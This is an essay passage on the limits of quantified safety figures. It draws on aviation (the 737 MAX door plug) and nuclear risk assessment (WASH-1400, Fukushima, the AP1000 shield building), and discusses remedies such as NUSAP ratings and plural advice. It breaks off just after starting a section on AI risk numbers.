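The MAX aircraft that crashed had a dangerous design, however carefully the factory assembled them. The door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024 was a different kind of failure, since preliminary reports indicated that the plug was missing bolts the design called for. Nobody died, although Downer thinks somebody probably would have if passengers had been sitting next to the plug. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, told employees, "We caused the problem, and we understand that."

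Missing bolts show that an aircraft's service record depends on manufacturing as well as design. A million safe flights by well-built aircraft are poor evidence about a badly built one, even if both have the same design. But missing bolts are almost no evidence about whether tests can capture how a properly fastened plug behaves.

Downer thinks ordinary rules and inspections should have caught such a simple mistake, and he worries more about what it suggests about Boeing. In his view, the company earned its safety record through expensive decisions that no regulator could fully specify or enforce, such as postponing a profitable innovation because nobody had enough experience with it. He argues that a company that forgets bolts is unlikely to be making those decisions well, and that the consequences may take decades to appear. He warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples,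 and his own evidence consists mainly of the blowout, the two MAX crashes and the problems with Boeing's Starliner space capsule.

### Does certification deserve the credit?

Many people in aviation would explain its safety differently. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, call Downer's account unconventional and report that the usual explanation is a strong ethos of compliance and certification combined with redundancy. *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the safety record as evidence that the regulators' review is reliable, and says that fewer than one in 45 million American flights ends in a fatal accident.

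A good record does not by itself show that a review is reliable, because a mediocre review would produce one too if decades of experience had already made the design safe. One of the ten experts whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed called the belief that certified aircraft are safe if everyone follows the procedures "a kind of social hypocrisy", because certification and procedures cover only a limited number of situations. Another described manufacturers that spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component and then refuse to touch it unless something goes badly wrong. Several interviewees expect AI to disrupt this design stability by speeding up change.

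Much evidence still supports the conventional explanation. Backups have saved many aircraft from otherwise fatal failures, and the missing bolts show what can happen when compliance lapses. Regulators also turn the lessons of accidents into rules, as the FAA did when it added an engine test after the Hudson ditching. Certification therefore partly reflects experience, so both explanations account for much of the safety record. They lead to different predictions about unfamiliar designs. If certification and redundancy account for most of the safety of jetliners, a radically new airliner that passes the same review should be about as safe as a conventional one from its first day in service. Downer would expect it to be less safe at first and to improve as engineers discovered its faults.

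The best test would be to rank new aircraft types by how much their designs had changed and then compare their first few million flights, counting only accidents that began with a fault in the aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) tracks accident rates by aircraft generation, but its main accident categories include runway excursions and flights into terrain, which often involve aircraft with no fault. Newer aircraft also tend to have better warning systems, so both explanations predict that later generations will crash less. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* shows a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate over two decades, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

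The Airbus A320 family's accident record hints at what such a comparison might find. The A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. In AirDisaster.com's early figures, the family had 0.67 fatal accidents per million flights, slightly more than the 737's 0.62. By early 2020, Naked Capitalism's figures were 0.08 for the A320 family and 0.23 for 737s other than the MAX. This fits Downer's expectation that engineers need time to make an innovation safe. However, the early A320 figure is based on only four accidents, the two sources may count accidents differently, and both include crashes that had nothing to do with the controls.

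Investigators' reports could provide separate evidence. If most accidents that began with a fault in the aircraft involved a broken rule, stricter compliance would probably have prevented them. If most involved aircraft that met every requirement, the requirements must have missed something. Downer says that the rare failures attributable to a jetliner's manufacturer almost always involve aircraft that met every requirement, but he gives no count to support this in his essay on the door plug.

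## Reactors and probabilities that experience cannot check

Aviation regulators can check their predictions against hundreds of millions of flying hours. Nuclear regulators make claims that are about as strong, with far less experience to check them against. Before 2011, an often-cited figure for the chance of a severe accident was one in 100,000 per reactor per year, or about one accident per 876 million reactor-hours. The world has only about 400 power reactors, and they differ from one another much more than airliners do.

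### From consequences to probabilities

The first official American study of a reactor disaster dealt mainly with the damage it would cause. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published the study, known as WASH-740, in 1957. The analysts assumed that a large reactor had released much of its radioactive material, and estimated that the worst case would bring 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The report's subtitle called such accidents "theoretically possible but highly improbable", but the analysts had no method for calculating the probability.

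Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, follows several other scholars in arguing that studies like this were politically awkward because the US government had committed itself to nuclear power while its own experts kept drawing attention to how bad an accident could be. In this account, the authorities turned to probability to separate "credible" accidents from "hypothetical" ones that politicians could ignore. Hendrie (1979), as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent Congress a statement with a more routine explanation, which is compatible with Downer's. According to the statement, the AEC began a new study in 1972 to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident.

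Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, WASH-1400, which the NRC published in 1975 after taking over the AEC's regulatory work. It was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) on reactors. Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the AEC, had wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, because earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. Downer reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had overseen the previous studies, thought it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from such meagre data, and lost the contract. (He also describes the "Rasmussen report" as a separate study from 1967, but it is another name for WASH-1400.)

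Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. The NRC said in its press release that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Its chairman called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk.

### The Lewis committee

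Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about WASH-1400, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group of seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but said they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low.

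The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had often used regulators' cautious assumptions, which made the risk look higher. It had also given operators no credit for improvising, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But the team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which probably made the risk look lower, and had dismissed fires and earthquakes as negligible without convincing the reviewers. Nobody could say which errors were larger. The reviewers were sure only that the error ranges were "greatly understated", because the data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong and nobody knew how to quantify common causes. Lewis agreed in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

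The nuclear industry disputed some of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. It concluded that WASH-1400's average was most likely twelve times too high and could not be as much as four times too low, but it found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports EPRI's view that the ranges were "perhaps understated" but not necessarily "greatly" so. The factor of 13 seems to support Lewis's use of "greatly."

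In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It also told its staff to use PRA more widely, mainly to compare designs and rank possible accidents.

Frank von Hippel, a member of the committee, also doubted that the method could give much confidence that core melts were far rarer than operating experience had already shown. The NRC's instructions to its staff included a similar warning.

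### Too few reactors and too many kinds

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. By the 3/r rule, that much operation without a core melt would show with 95% confidence that the melt rate is no more than about one per 6,700 reactor-years. The table shows how much accident-free operation would be needed to support three well-known claims.

| Claimed rate, per reactor per year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time with 400 reactors |
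|---|---|---|
| One in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 60,000 | 150 years |
| One in 100,000 (often cited before 2011) | 300,000 | 750 years |
| One in 1.6 million (the EPR reactor) | 4.8 million | 12,000 years |

The last claim comes from the French manufacturer Areva, which gave it to a British regulator as the core damage rate for its new EPR design and called the chance of a meltdown "infinitesimal". Downer argues that even if all 400 or so reactors operating in 2011 had started up at the dawn of the nuclear age and never had an accident, their record would be about ten times too short. That is correct for the one-in-100,000 figure. If they had started in the mid-1950s, they would have run for about 22,000 reactor-years, and checking the figure takes 300,000.

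Adding up the years also assumes that one reactor's record applies to another. Some reactors use ordinary water under pressure, some let the water boil, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and manufacturers adapt individual plants to local conditions such as the risk of floods and earthquakes. Reactor designs have been less stable than airliner designs, so an old reactor's record is less useful for judging a new one than an old airliner's would be. If only a tenth of the 20,000 reactor-years came from sufficiently similar reactors, a perfect record would support a rate no lower than about one in 670 per reactor-year.

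Analysts can still use operating experience to check the calculation's estimates of how often common failures happen, such as a pump failing or a plant losing outside power. But these checks cannot confirm the overall figure, because they do not show how failures combine in a real emergency or whether the analysts have left out an important kind of accident.

### Counting the accidents

An operating record too short to confirm a very low accident rate can still contradict one. Downer cites two estimates of how often serious accidents have happened. The physicist M. V. Ramana put the rate at one in 3,000 reactor-years, and the philosopher Behnam Taebi and colleagues put it between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. Reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, so these rates imply four to eleven serious accidents. The famous ones are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and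 Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami. A count of eleven must also include less serious accidents.

Even for the famous accidents alone, the answer depends on how one counts them. The table below uses the current total of about 20,000 reactor-years.

| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
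| All three, Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000 |

WASH-1400's figure of one in 20,000 is inside the interval only if Fukushima counts as one accident rather than three. The figure of one in 100,000 is outside all four intervals, though it narrowly misses the one in the third row.

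WASH-1400 gave a rate per reactor, so the three cores that melted at Fukushima should count as three when estimating how often cores melt. But they are much weaker evidence than three separate accidents, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. The intervals assume independent accidents, so those in the second and fourth rows are too narrow. Calculating risk for one reactor at a time can also miss the danger that neighbouring reactors fail together. Fukushima had six reactors on one site, and radiation from the first explosion hampered work on the other reactors.

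Whether to leave out Chernobyl depends on what the rate is for. WASH-1400 assessed American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. An estimate that excludes Chernobyl should also exclude the years that similar reactors ran safely, which would raise the rates in the last two rows slightly. The American record is one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If WASH-1400 was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 22%, so the American record alone does not refute it.

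Downer's *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014) describes the observed reliability of reactors as "orders-of-magnitude lower than assessments claim". His example is the claim made for the EPR, but no EPR had begun operating when he wrote, and its designers could fairly reply that the earlier accidents happened at older kinds of reactor. Ramana's one in 3,000 is about seven times WASH-1400's figure and 33 times the figure of one in 100,000. Downer acknowledges in passing that small numbers and different ways of grouping reactors make such comparisons difficult. The record is good evidence against the more optimistic claims about existing reactors, but it doesn't show that WASH-1400's figure was wrong by orders of magnitude.

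It fits the industry's correction of WASH-1400 even less well. If the average was twelve times too high, even one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would be unlikely.

### How assessments survive accidents

Downer is more interested in why accidents have reduced people's trust in the calculations so little. He accepts that scientists should not drop a theory whenever an observation contradicts it. Somebody who finds that water boils at 98 degrees probably has a faulty thermometer. But he thinks the accounts people gave of Fukushima made it too easy to blame something other than the calculations every time, and he sorts these accounts into four defences.

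The interpretive defence is that the assessment did not fail. Engineers design a plant to survive a specified set of conditions, called its design basis, and the tsunami at Fukushima was far outside it. According to one account that Downer quotes, the wave was about 49 feet high and the backup generators were 33 feet above sea level. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, said the affected plants had "acted as they were meant to". Downer replies that choosing the design basis is part of the assessment, so the assessment fails if the design basis leaves out a foreseeable tsunami.

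This seems right if the public hears only a total. Geologists knew that a similar tsunami had hit the area in 869, and evidence suggested that one came about every thousand years. Even if only one such tsunami in ten caused a meltdown, that would be one meltdown in 10,000 years, ten times the often-cited rate for all accidents. But an engineer who had clearly said "one in 100,000, not counting tsunamis" could fairly say that Fukushima did not contradict the number. The defence is also reasonable after a minor malfunction, because containment buildings are there to keep some failures from harming the public.

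People who use the relevance defence accept that one assessment failed but say we can learn little about others from that failure. After Fukushima, they pointed to the age of the reactors or to Japan's weak regulation. Downer answers that the reactors were an American design, that 23 American plants still used it, and that regulators had repeatedly reassessed it and declared it safe. He also notes that in 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote that the design used at Chernobyl, three years before the accident there, made an accident like Three Mile Island "practically impossible".

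Chernobyl shows when the defence can be legitimate. In that type of reactor, boiling in the cooling water could increase the power, and this helped to cause the explosion. Most Western reactors are designed to prevent such an increase, which is a good reason to treat the accident as less relevant to them. A reactor simply being Soviet, Japanese or old is a much weaker reason. Downer adds that if reactors are too different for their accidents to count, their years without accidents should not count either.

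A successful relevance defence can greatly change what people should believe. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that the true rate is one accident per 100,000 reactor-years and thinks the only alternative is one per 5,000. After three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, her confidence in the lower rate should fall to about 5%. If she decides that Chernobyl does not count, leaving two accidents, she can still be about 50% confident.

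The compliance defence is that people who broke the rules are to blame. The company that ran Fukushima had concealed safety breaches for years, and a commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "man-made". After Chernobyl, a Soviet court sent the plant's director and five others to prison. Downer does not deny that such failings contribute to accidents. But he says that people in every large organisation break rules and that no rulebook covers every emergency, so assuming perfect obedience in a risk assessment is a mistake much like underestimating earthquakes. He points out that nobody concludes a country can abolish crime just because any particular crime could have been avoided.

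Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a well-run reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, but one reactor in twenty is so badly run that its chance is one in 1,000. The average across all reactors is then about one in 17,000, and the badly run ones account for most of that risk. An analyst may quote the lower figure for a plant that follows the rules, but only if the analyst makes that condition clear. Appealing to the condition becomes a way of avoiding refutation when regulators quote the figure for real plants and mention the condition only after an accident.

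People who offer what Downer calls the redemption defence admit that the calculation was wrong but say that experts have since corrected it. After Fukushima, the NRC found that it had given too little weight in its assessments to threats to emergency generators, and the IAEA announced a five-point plan. But in 2012 the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the lessons of its own review. Its chairman voted against.

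This is the most respectable of the four defences, since aviation became safe by finding and fixing faults. Airlines, however, fly so much that they soon discover whether a fix has worked and what else is wrong. Downer objects that nuclear experts can show that they have dealt with tsunamis but not how many other mistakes remain. The head of an NRC study of flooding, for example, said that a plant in South Carolina would almost certainly melt down if a dam upstream failed. Engineers who correct a fault can reasonably lower their estimate of that danger, but they should also raise their estimate of dangers they have not thought of, because the fault is evidence that such dangers exist. If they drop every accident from the record once they have fixed its cause, the record will always show zero accidents.

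Each of the four defences contains some truth, as Downer says, but together they can explain away almost any accident. Defenders can say that the plant met its specification, that it was unusual, that somebody broke a rule or that engineers have fixed the problem. Analysts could prevent this by writing down in advance which hazards their figure covers, how much rule-breaking it allows for and which other reactors' accidents would count against it. They could still defend the figure after an accident, but they could not change those conditions.

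### The case for risk assessment

Many practitioners would say that all of this criticism applies to a use of PRA they do not recommend. Their best historical example is Three Mile Island. Regulators had worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important contributors to the risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Less than seven months later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island failed after a routine disturbance, causing a small leak, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water.

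The warning about small leaks was specific, and it was useful whether the true rate of core melts was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000. Predicting "human error" was not very impressive, because the category is so broad. Lewis and colleagues also credited WASH-1400 with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers, contaminated land and other long-term damage. Downer therefore goes too far when he says that the study ended official scrutiny of consequences, although its widely read summary did give them too little attention.

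Practitioners also stress that the calculated risk is only one part of a decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its approach "risk-informed" and says that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2004, arguing that regulators use its results alongside traditional safety requirements. A plant must have backups and a containment building even if the calculated risk would be low without them.

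A risk calculation of doubtful reliability can still be useful for ranking a plant's weaknesses, although Downer asks rhetorically what purpose one could serve. Suppose the calculated risk of core damage is one in 100,000 a year, and a broken pump would triple it. If the plant runs for three months with the pump broken, the added risk is about one in 200,000. Now suppose the analysts have overlooked a tsunami risk that makes the true yearly risk one in 5,000. If the pump would not help in a tsunami, its breakdown still adds one in 200,000, and a manager can compare that with a faulty valve that adds one in a million.

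The manager would be wrong to conclude that the pump was the plant's most urgent problem, because an overlooked hazard does not appear on the list. At Fukushima, a higher sea wall might have been worth more than any number of repairs. Downer's critique therefore affects the ranking, but much less than the total, because a good ranking of known weaknesses is useful even if it is incomplete, while one large omission can make the total wrong by a factor of a hundred.

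Practitioners can fairly say that they understand these limits, but Downer argues that specialists discuss their doubts among themselves while politicians and the public receive the figure without them. He quotes NRC guidelines from 2004 that advise staff against saying "I cannot guarantee", because such statements contribute to public outrage. If he is right, it is not enough for the NRC to reply that its engineers never rely on the total alone.

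Some decisions do depend on the total. A government that leaves the cost of accidents out of its comparison of energy sources needs to know that accidents are rare enough to ignore, and learning which pump matters most will not help. In 1972, Congress also needed to know how likely an accident was, because it wanted advice on the law that limits what nuclear companies must pay after one.

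## When a safety figure stops being usable, and what to do then

A safety assessment can also determine who gets to decide. In April 2011, about a month after the Fukushima accident, the operator of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant sued the state of Vermont. The state wanted to close the ageing reactor, which was similar in design to those at Fukushima, when its licence expired in 2012. The operator pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recently renewed the licence for another twenty years. In 2013 an appeal court ruled that the state could not overrule the NRC, which had sole authority over reactor safety. The operator later closed the plant for economic reasons.

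In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) use the case to show how much authority nuclear safety assessments have. The ruling meant that Vermont could not act on its doubts, however good they were. It does not prove that the judges took the NRC's figures as fact, because a court can give an agency the final say without believing its calculations.

### Economic forecasts and safety figures

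Governments openly treat economic forecasts as provisional. A finance minister expects economists to disagree about next year's growth, knows that all of them may be wrong and keeps some money in reserve. In *Regimes of Fractured Objectivity*, Downer contrasts this with technological risk, where governments prefer a single expert consensus and rely on correct procedure to validate it. He calls the second approach a "civic epistemology", a term Jasanoff uses in *Civic Epistemologies* for how the public in a particular culture expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge.

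Downer and Ramana give two reasons why people trust engineers more than economists. People think of engineering as measurement and calculation rather than opinion, and they see it work every day when cars start and bridges stay up. People are cautious about a stock-market prediction even if an able and honest economist made it.

Economists get far more feedback than reactor analysts. Anyone who predicts 2% growth finds out within a couple of years whether it happened, and frequent mistakes have taught people to be careful with such predictions. But before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors accepted a top credit rating on bundled mortgages as a fact about how safe the mortgages were.

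### When treating safety as fact works

Downer's useful fiction works well enough under what he calls functional objectivity, in which institutions turn messy hazards into standard measures that people can audit, compare and act on.

Suppose a regulator allows one dangerous failure a year for every 100,000 gas boilers. Manufacturers know what they have to achieve, inspectors in different towns reach the same decisions, and buyers do not need to understand boilers. The tests behind the figure still involve judgement, and the true failure rate might be ten times higher. If it is, and a million homes have the boiler, about 100 boilers will fail dangerously in the first year instead of ten, and the regulator will find out.

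The AP1000, the Westinghouse design that the NRC approved for the two new reactors in Georgia, is a very different case. Westinghouse calculated that each reactor would have a core melt once in 2.4 million years and a large release of radioactive material once in 27 million. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors were AP1000s, there would be one core melt about every 6,000 years. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be one about every 600 years, and regulators could see no sign of the mistake for several generations.

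Downer calls this condition fractured objectivity. The possible harm is so great that regulators need an implausible degree of certainty, but they get little feedback. Small modelling choices can dominate the result, and experts' usual rules of thumb become less reliable.

### A dispute about a concrete wall

The AP1000's emergency cooling system shows how much one modelling choice can matter. The reactor is inside a steel vessel, and a concrete shield building with a large water tank in its roof surrounds the vessel. If normal cooling fails, valves open and water runs down over the hot steel. Evaporation and rising air carry the heat away for up to 72 hours without outside electricity. This depends on the building surviving whatever caused the emergency, such as an earthquake.

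Westinghouse designed the building as a set of factory-made modules of steel and concrete. It had agreed with the NRC to assess them under the American Concrete Institute's code. But the weaker type of module, which makes up about 60% of the walls, failed a test of whether it would bend without breaking. Westinghouse lacked the facilities to run another of the tests on either type, so it used a computer simulation based on data from similar structures.

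John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since it began in 1974, filed a formal dissent. The NRC replied that the code was not written with such modules in mind, that the simulation included safety margins, and that the code was not mandatory. Ma answered that an unfamiliar kind of building called for more caution, and that nobody could tell whether a margin was cautious without understanding the structure. The NRC approved the design.

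The building may well be strong enough, and Downer and Ramana do not claim that the AP1000 is less safe than other reactors. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong enough earthquake happens once in 10,000 years and there is a 1% chance that Ma is right and the building would fail, causing a core melt. This adds one in a million to the yearly risk, more than twice Westinghouse's figure for all causes combined. With these numbers, even someone who is 99% sure the NRC was right about the wall could not accept the published total.

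### Varied expertise, planning and restraint

Downer makes three proposals for technologies past this boundary. Governments should cultivate varied expertise instead of a single authoritative voice. They should put more emphasis on resilience, the ability to cope with an accident, while still calculating the probability of one. They should accept that restraint "may at times be the only responsible policy".

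The AP1000 shows what varied expertise can add. When the British nuclear regulator certified the design in 2017, it raised several issues that the NRC had not. Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, argued that there was another possible problem with the openings in the shield building that supply the cooling system with air. They would expose the steel vessel to moisture, he said, and let radioactive material escape if the vessel leaked. Westinghouse and the NRC said that inspections would find any corrosion in time. Gundersen pointed out that at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, corrosion had gone through the containment's metal before anyone found it in 2009.

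Neither Westinghouse nor the NRC was formally obliged to answer Gundersen. A regulator that wanted varied expertise could require such an answer and pay outside engineers to look for faults. This would make some omissions less likely and let politicians see where the experts disagree, though it would not produce a reliable accident rate.

The second proposal would affect where governments allow reactors and how they prepare for accidents. The Indian Point plant, which closed in 2021, was 35 miles north of Manhattan. Downer and Ramana argue that confidence in the calculations made such a site acceptable. They also say that American rules on evacuation zones and stocks of medicine cover minor leaks but not more serious accidents. This is somewhat too sweeping, because the government task force that proposed the present ten-mile evacuation zone in 1978 did consider core melts. But it relied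 partly on WASH-1400 to judge how far dangerous doses were likely to reach.

In March 2011 American officials advised US citizens within 50 miles of Fukushima to leave. The same radius around the Indian Point nuclear plant would have included Manhattan. A planner who believes a severe accident will happen once in millions of years has little reason to work out how to evacuate Manhattan. If the planner found that figure unusable, they would want to know how long the roads would take to clear, what would happen to hospital patients and whether people would be safer indoors. If no workable plan existed, that would be a good reason to build the reactor somewhere else.

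Planning of this kind also protects people from accidents whose causes nobody has thought of. A remote site helps whether the reactor melts because of a tsunami, a brittle wall or a maintenance error. An evacuation plan is less dependable, since an earthquake that damages a reactor can also block the roads.

A government can show restraint without banning a technology. It could refuse a reactor near a large city but allow the same design in a remote area, or approve one plant and wait before ordering ten more. Downer and Ramana leave open whether countries should use nuclear power at all.

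### Attaching a quality rating to the number

Critics of safety figures can still use numbers. Kovacic examines five alternative approaches to quantification that grew out of criticism from science and technology studies (STS). One is NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990 and named for its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the spread is how inexact a number is, the assessment is an expert judgement of its reliability, and the pedigree is an evaluation of how people produced it.

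The table applies the notation to Westinghouse's core-melt figure. The last three entries are illustrations and do not come from an official rating.

| Part | Entry for the AP1000 |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unit | Core melts per reactor-year |
| Spread | Ten times higher or lower, from doubts about the inputs |
| Assessment | Useful for comparing designs, unreliable as a total, more likely too low than too high |
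| Pedigree (0 to 4) | Component failure data 3, model of the cooling system 2, check of the total against experience 0 |

An engineer could accept a number produced this way when choosing between two valves, but because of the zero, a planner should not use it to decide whether New York needs an evacuation plan.

Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) developed a related grading system that ranges from statistically valid estimates to informed guesses, with simple rules for working out the grade of a result from the grades of its inputs. In the earlier example, a reactor loses outside power, its generator fails and its pump fails. Records may provide good estimates of the first two probabilities, while the third is a guess about how the pump behaves when the generator has already failed. A cautious rule would give the product of the three the grade of its weakest input, so the result would be graded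 as a guess.

*Towards a Synthesis*, a paper on three applications of NUSAP, also presents a "diagnostic diagram" that compares how strongly each input affects the result with how well founded that input is. Analysts can use it to see which weak inputs matter most. In the same example, they would probably start with the pump.

The ratings are themselves expert judgements, and they cannot measure the risk from an accident missing from the model. A minister can also quote the number and leave out everything else.

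### Giving several answers

In *Keep It Complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that experts should resist pressure to simplify uncertain advice into a single recommendation. He wanted them to give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions behind each. Politicians would then have to take responsibility for choosing among the conclusions.

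For the AP1000, plural and conditional advice might look like this. The record of past reactors here is five melted cores in 20,000 reactor-years.

| If you believe that... | Core melts per reactor-year | Chance of a melt in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis is complete, and staff and equipment perform as assumed | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| There is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the reactor is only as safe as past ones | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
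| The reactor is only as safe as past ones | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 67 |

Some advisers would add that nobody can justify any of these numbers for a new design, and that the government should concentrate on what a core melt would do.

A minister may not need to choose among all of these views. Downer and Ramana suggest that economists could look for the point at which the cost of accidents would become untenable. Suppose a plant generates eight billion kilowatt-hours a year and the government values its advantages over the next best source at one cent per kilowatt-hour, or $80 million a year. If every core melt cost $500 billion, the expected cost of accidents would cancel those advantages if the plant averaged one melt every 6,250 years.

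The plant would be worth building under the first two views but not under the third. The minister can therefore ignore the argument about whether the risk is one in 340,000 or one in 2.4 million, and concentrate on whether the new design is clearly safer than the old ones. By the 3/r rule, supporting a rate of one in 6,250 would take about 19,000 reactor-years without a melt. That is still far too long for a new design, but much closer to actual experience than the seven million reactor-years Westinghouse's figure would need. The calculation uses only averages, and a small country that could not survive a $500 billion loss might refuse the plant anyway.

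### Discretion and powerful interests

A minister who can choose among three views can choose the one that suits a friend in the nuclear industry. Porter's history suggests that people demand fixed rules because they fear such favouritism, and Downer and Ramana give more reason to fear it. Experts often move between the NRC and the companies it regulates, and manufacturers carry out most of the analyses. An outbreak of food poisoning can quickly expose a lax food regulator, but a nuclear regulator could underestimate the risk by orders of magnitude for decades before anyone noticed. Downer and Ramana add that even honest people who share the industry's outlook may interpret ambiguous rules in its favour without realising it.

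The NRC used discretion in the AP1000 case despite its rules and calculations. It decided that the concrete code was not binding. It also conceded that the changes needed to satisfy Ma would make the building more robust, but said it had no power to require them. Outsiders can follow this argument only because a formal procedure allowed Ma to record his dissent and obliged the NRC to reply.

Governments could therefore make rules about how officials use their judgement. They could require a minister to say publicly which assumptions she accepted, publish the dissenting opinions and explain what evidence would change her mind. This would not stop a corrupt minister from inventing good reasons. Where people can check a safety figure against experience, as with the boilers, a fixed limit is still better protection.

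Companies could also abuse plural advice by paying for doubts about well-established science, as tobacco and oil companies have done. Downer and Ramana respond that climate scientists who play down their uncertainties are like a doctor who promises that a broken arm will definitely heal, which is slightly overconfident, while nuclear regulators are more like a doctor who promises that a patient will never break his arm again. They limit special treatment to the second kind of claim, so governments need a way to tell the two apart.

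### The victims of restraint

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid an activity unless someone can show that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that they would rule out every option, because doing nothing also has risks. For example, a country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal instead.

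In a hypothetical case, smoke from a coal plant kills 50 people a year, or 3,000 over 60 years, and a severe reactor accident would eventually kill 30,000. The reactor would be more dangerous only if its chance of such an accident exceeded 10% over 60 years, or about one in 600 a year. Past reactors have had severe accidents much less often than that. On these numbers, even someone who completely distrusts Westinghouse's calculation should prefer the reactor.

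If the alternative is a mixture of wind power and storage that kills two people a year, the reactor is safer only if it has fewer than about one accident in 15,000 years. Past reactors have not clearly achieved that, so the decision depends on whether to trust the claims made for the new design. Refusing the reactor is much easier to defend in this case, because it would cause few deaths and the government could change its mind later.

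Downer can accept this objection because he says only that restraint may sometimes be necessary. Sunstein supports a narrower principle of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments also consider what the precautions cost. The two positions are compatible, but a government that refuses a technology should have to identify the likely alternative and estimate how many people it would harm.

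### Deciding where the boundary lies

Somebody also has to decide which technologies are past the point where a safety figure is usable, and the people involved will often have an interest in the answer. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer describes a manager of Chinese infrastructure who told a forum on nuclear energy that engineers could make reactors safe the way they had made air travel safe. Opponents of a technology have the opposite incentive, and could claim that almost any accident would be catastrophic and almost any figure unverifiable.

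Whether a safety figure is usable depends partly on how long it would take to test. The world's jets fly enough hours in about eight months to test a rate of one systems accident in ten million hours. Collecting enough operating experience to support the AP1000's core-melt figure would take about 18,000 years, even if every reactor in the world were an AP1000. Regulators can also ask several teams to assess the same plant separately and see how much their results differ.

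How much harm counts as extreme is a matter of moral and political judgement, which these calculations cannot replace. The refrigerated ammonia tank's failure rate is also very hard to check, but the tank's worst accident would probably affect a much smaller area than a reactor's. Reasonable people could disagree about which side of the boundary the tank belongs on.

The disagreement matters less if governments set a different boundary for each response. A second assessment by an independent team is cheap compared with a power plant, so a regulator could ask for one whenever it was unsure about a figure. Moving a plant away from a city costs more and needs stronger reasons. Refusing a technology altogether can lead to deaths, so a government should do it only when the possible harm is extreme, no one can check the figure against experience, and a tolerable alternative exists.

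## How the risks of advanced AI are put into numbers

Westinghouse gave its regulator a yearly probability that the core of its new reactor would melt. Companies that develop advanced AI rarely publish comparable estimates. Their safety documents contain many numbers, but most measure how a system performed in a test. Readers could easily mistake these results for estimates of risk.

"Advanced AI" here means general-purpose systems that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers call a trained system a "model", which is different from the models that engineers use to calculate risk.

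### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

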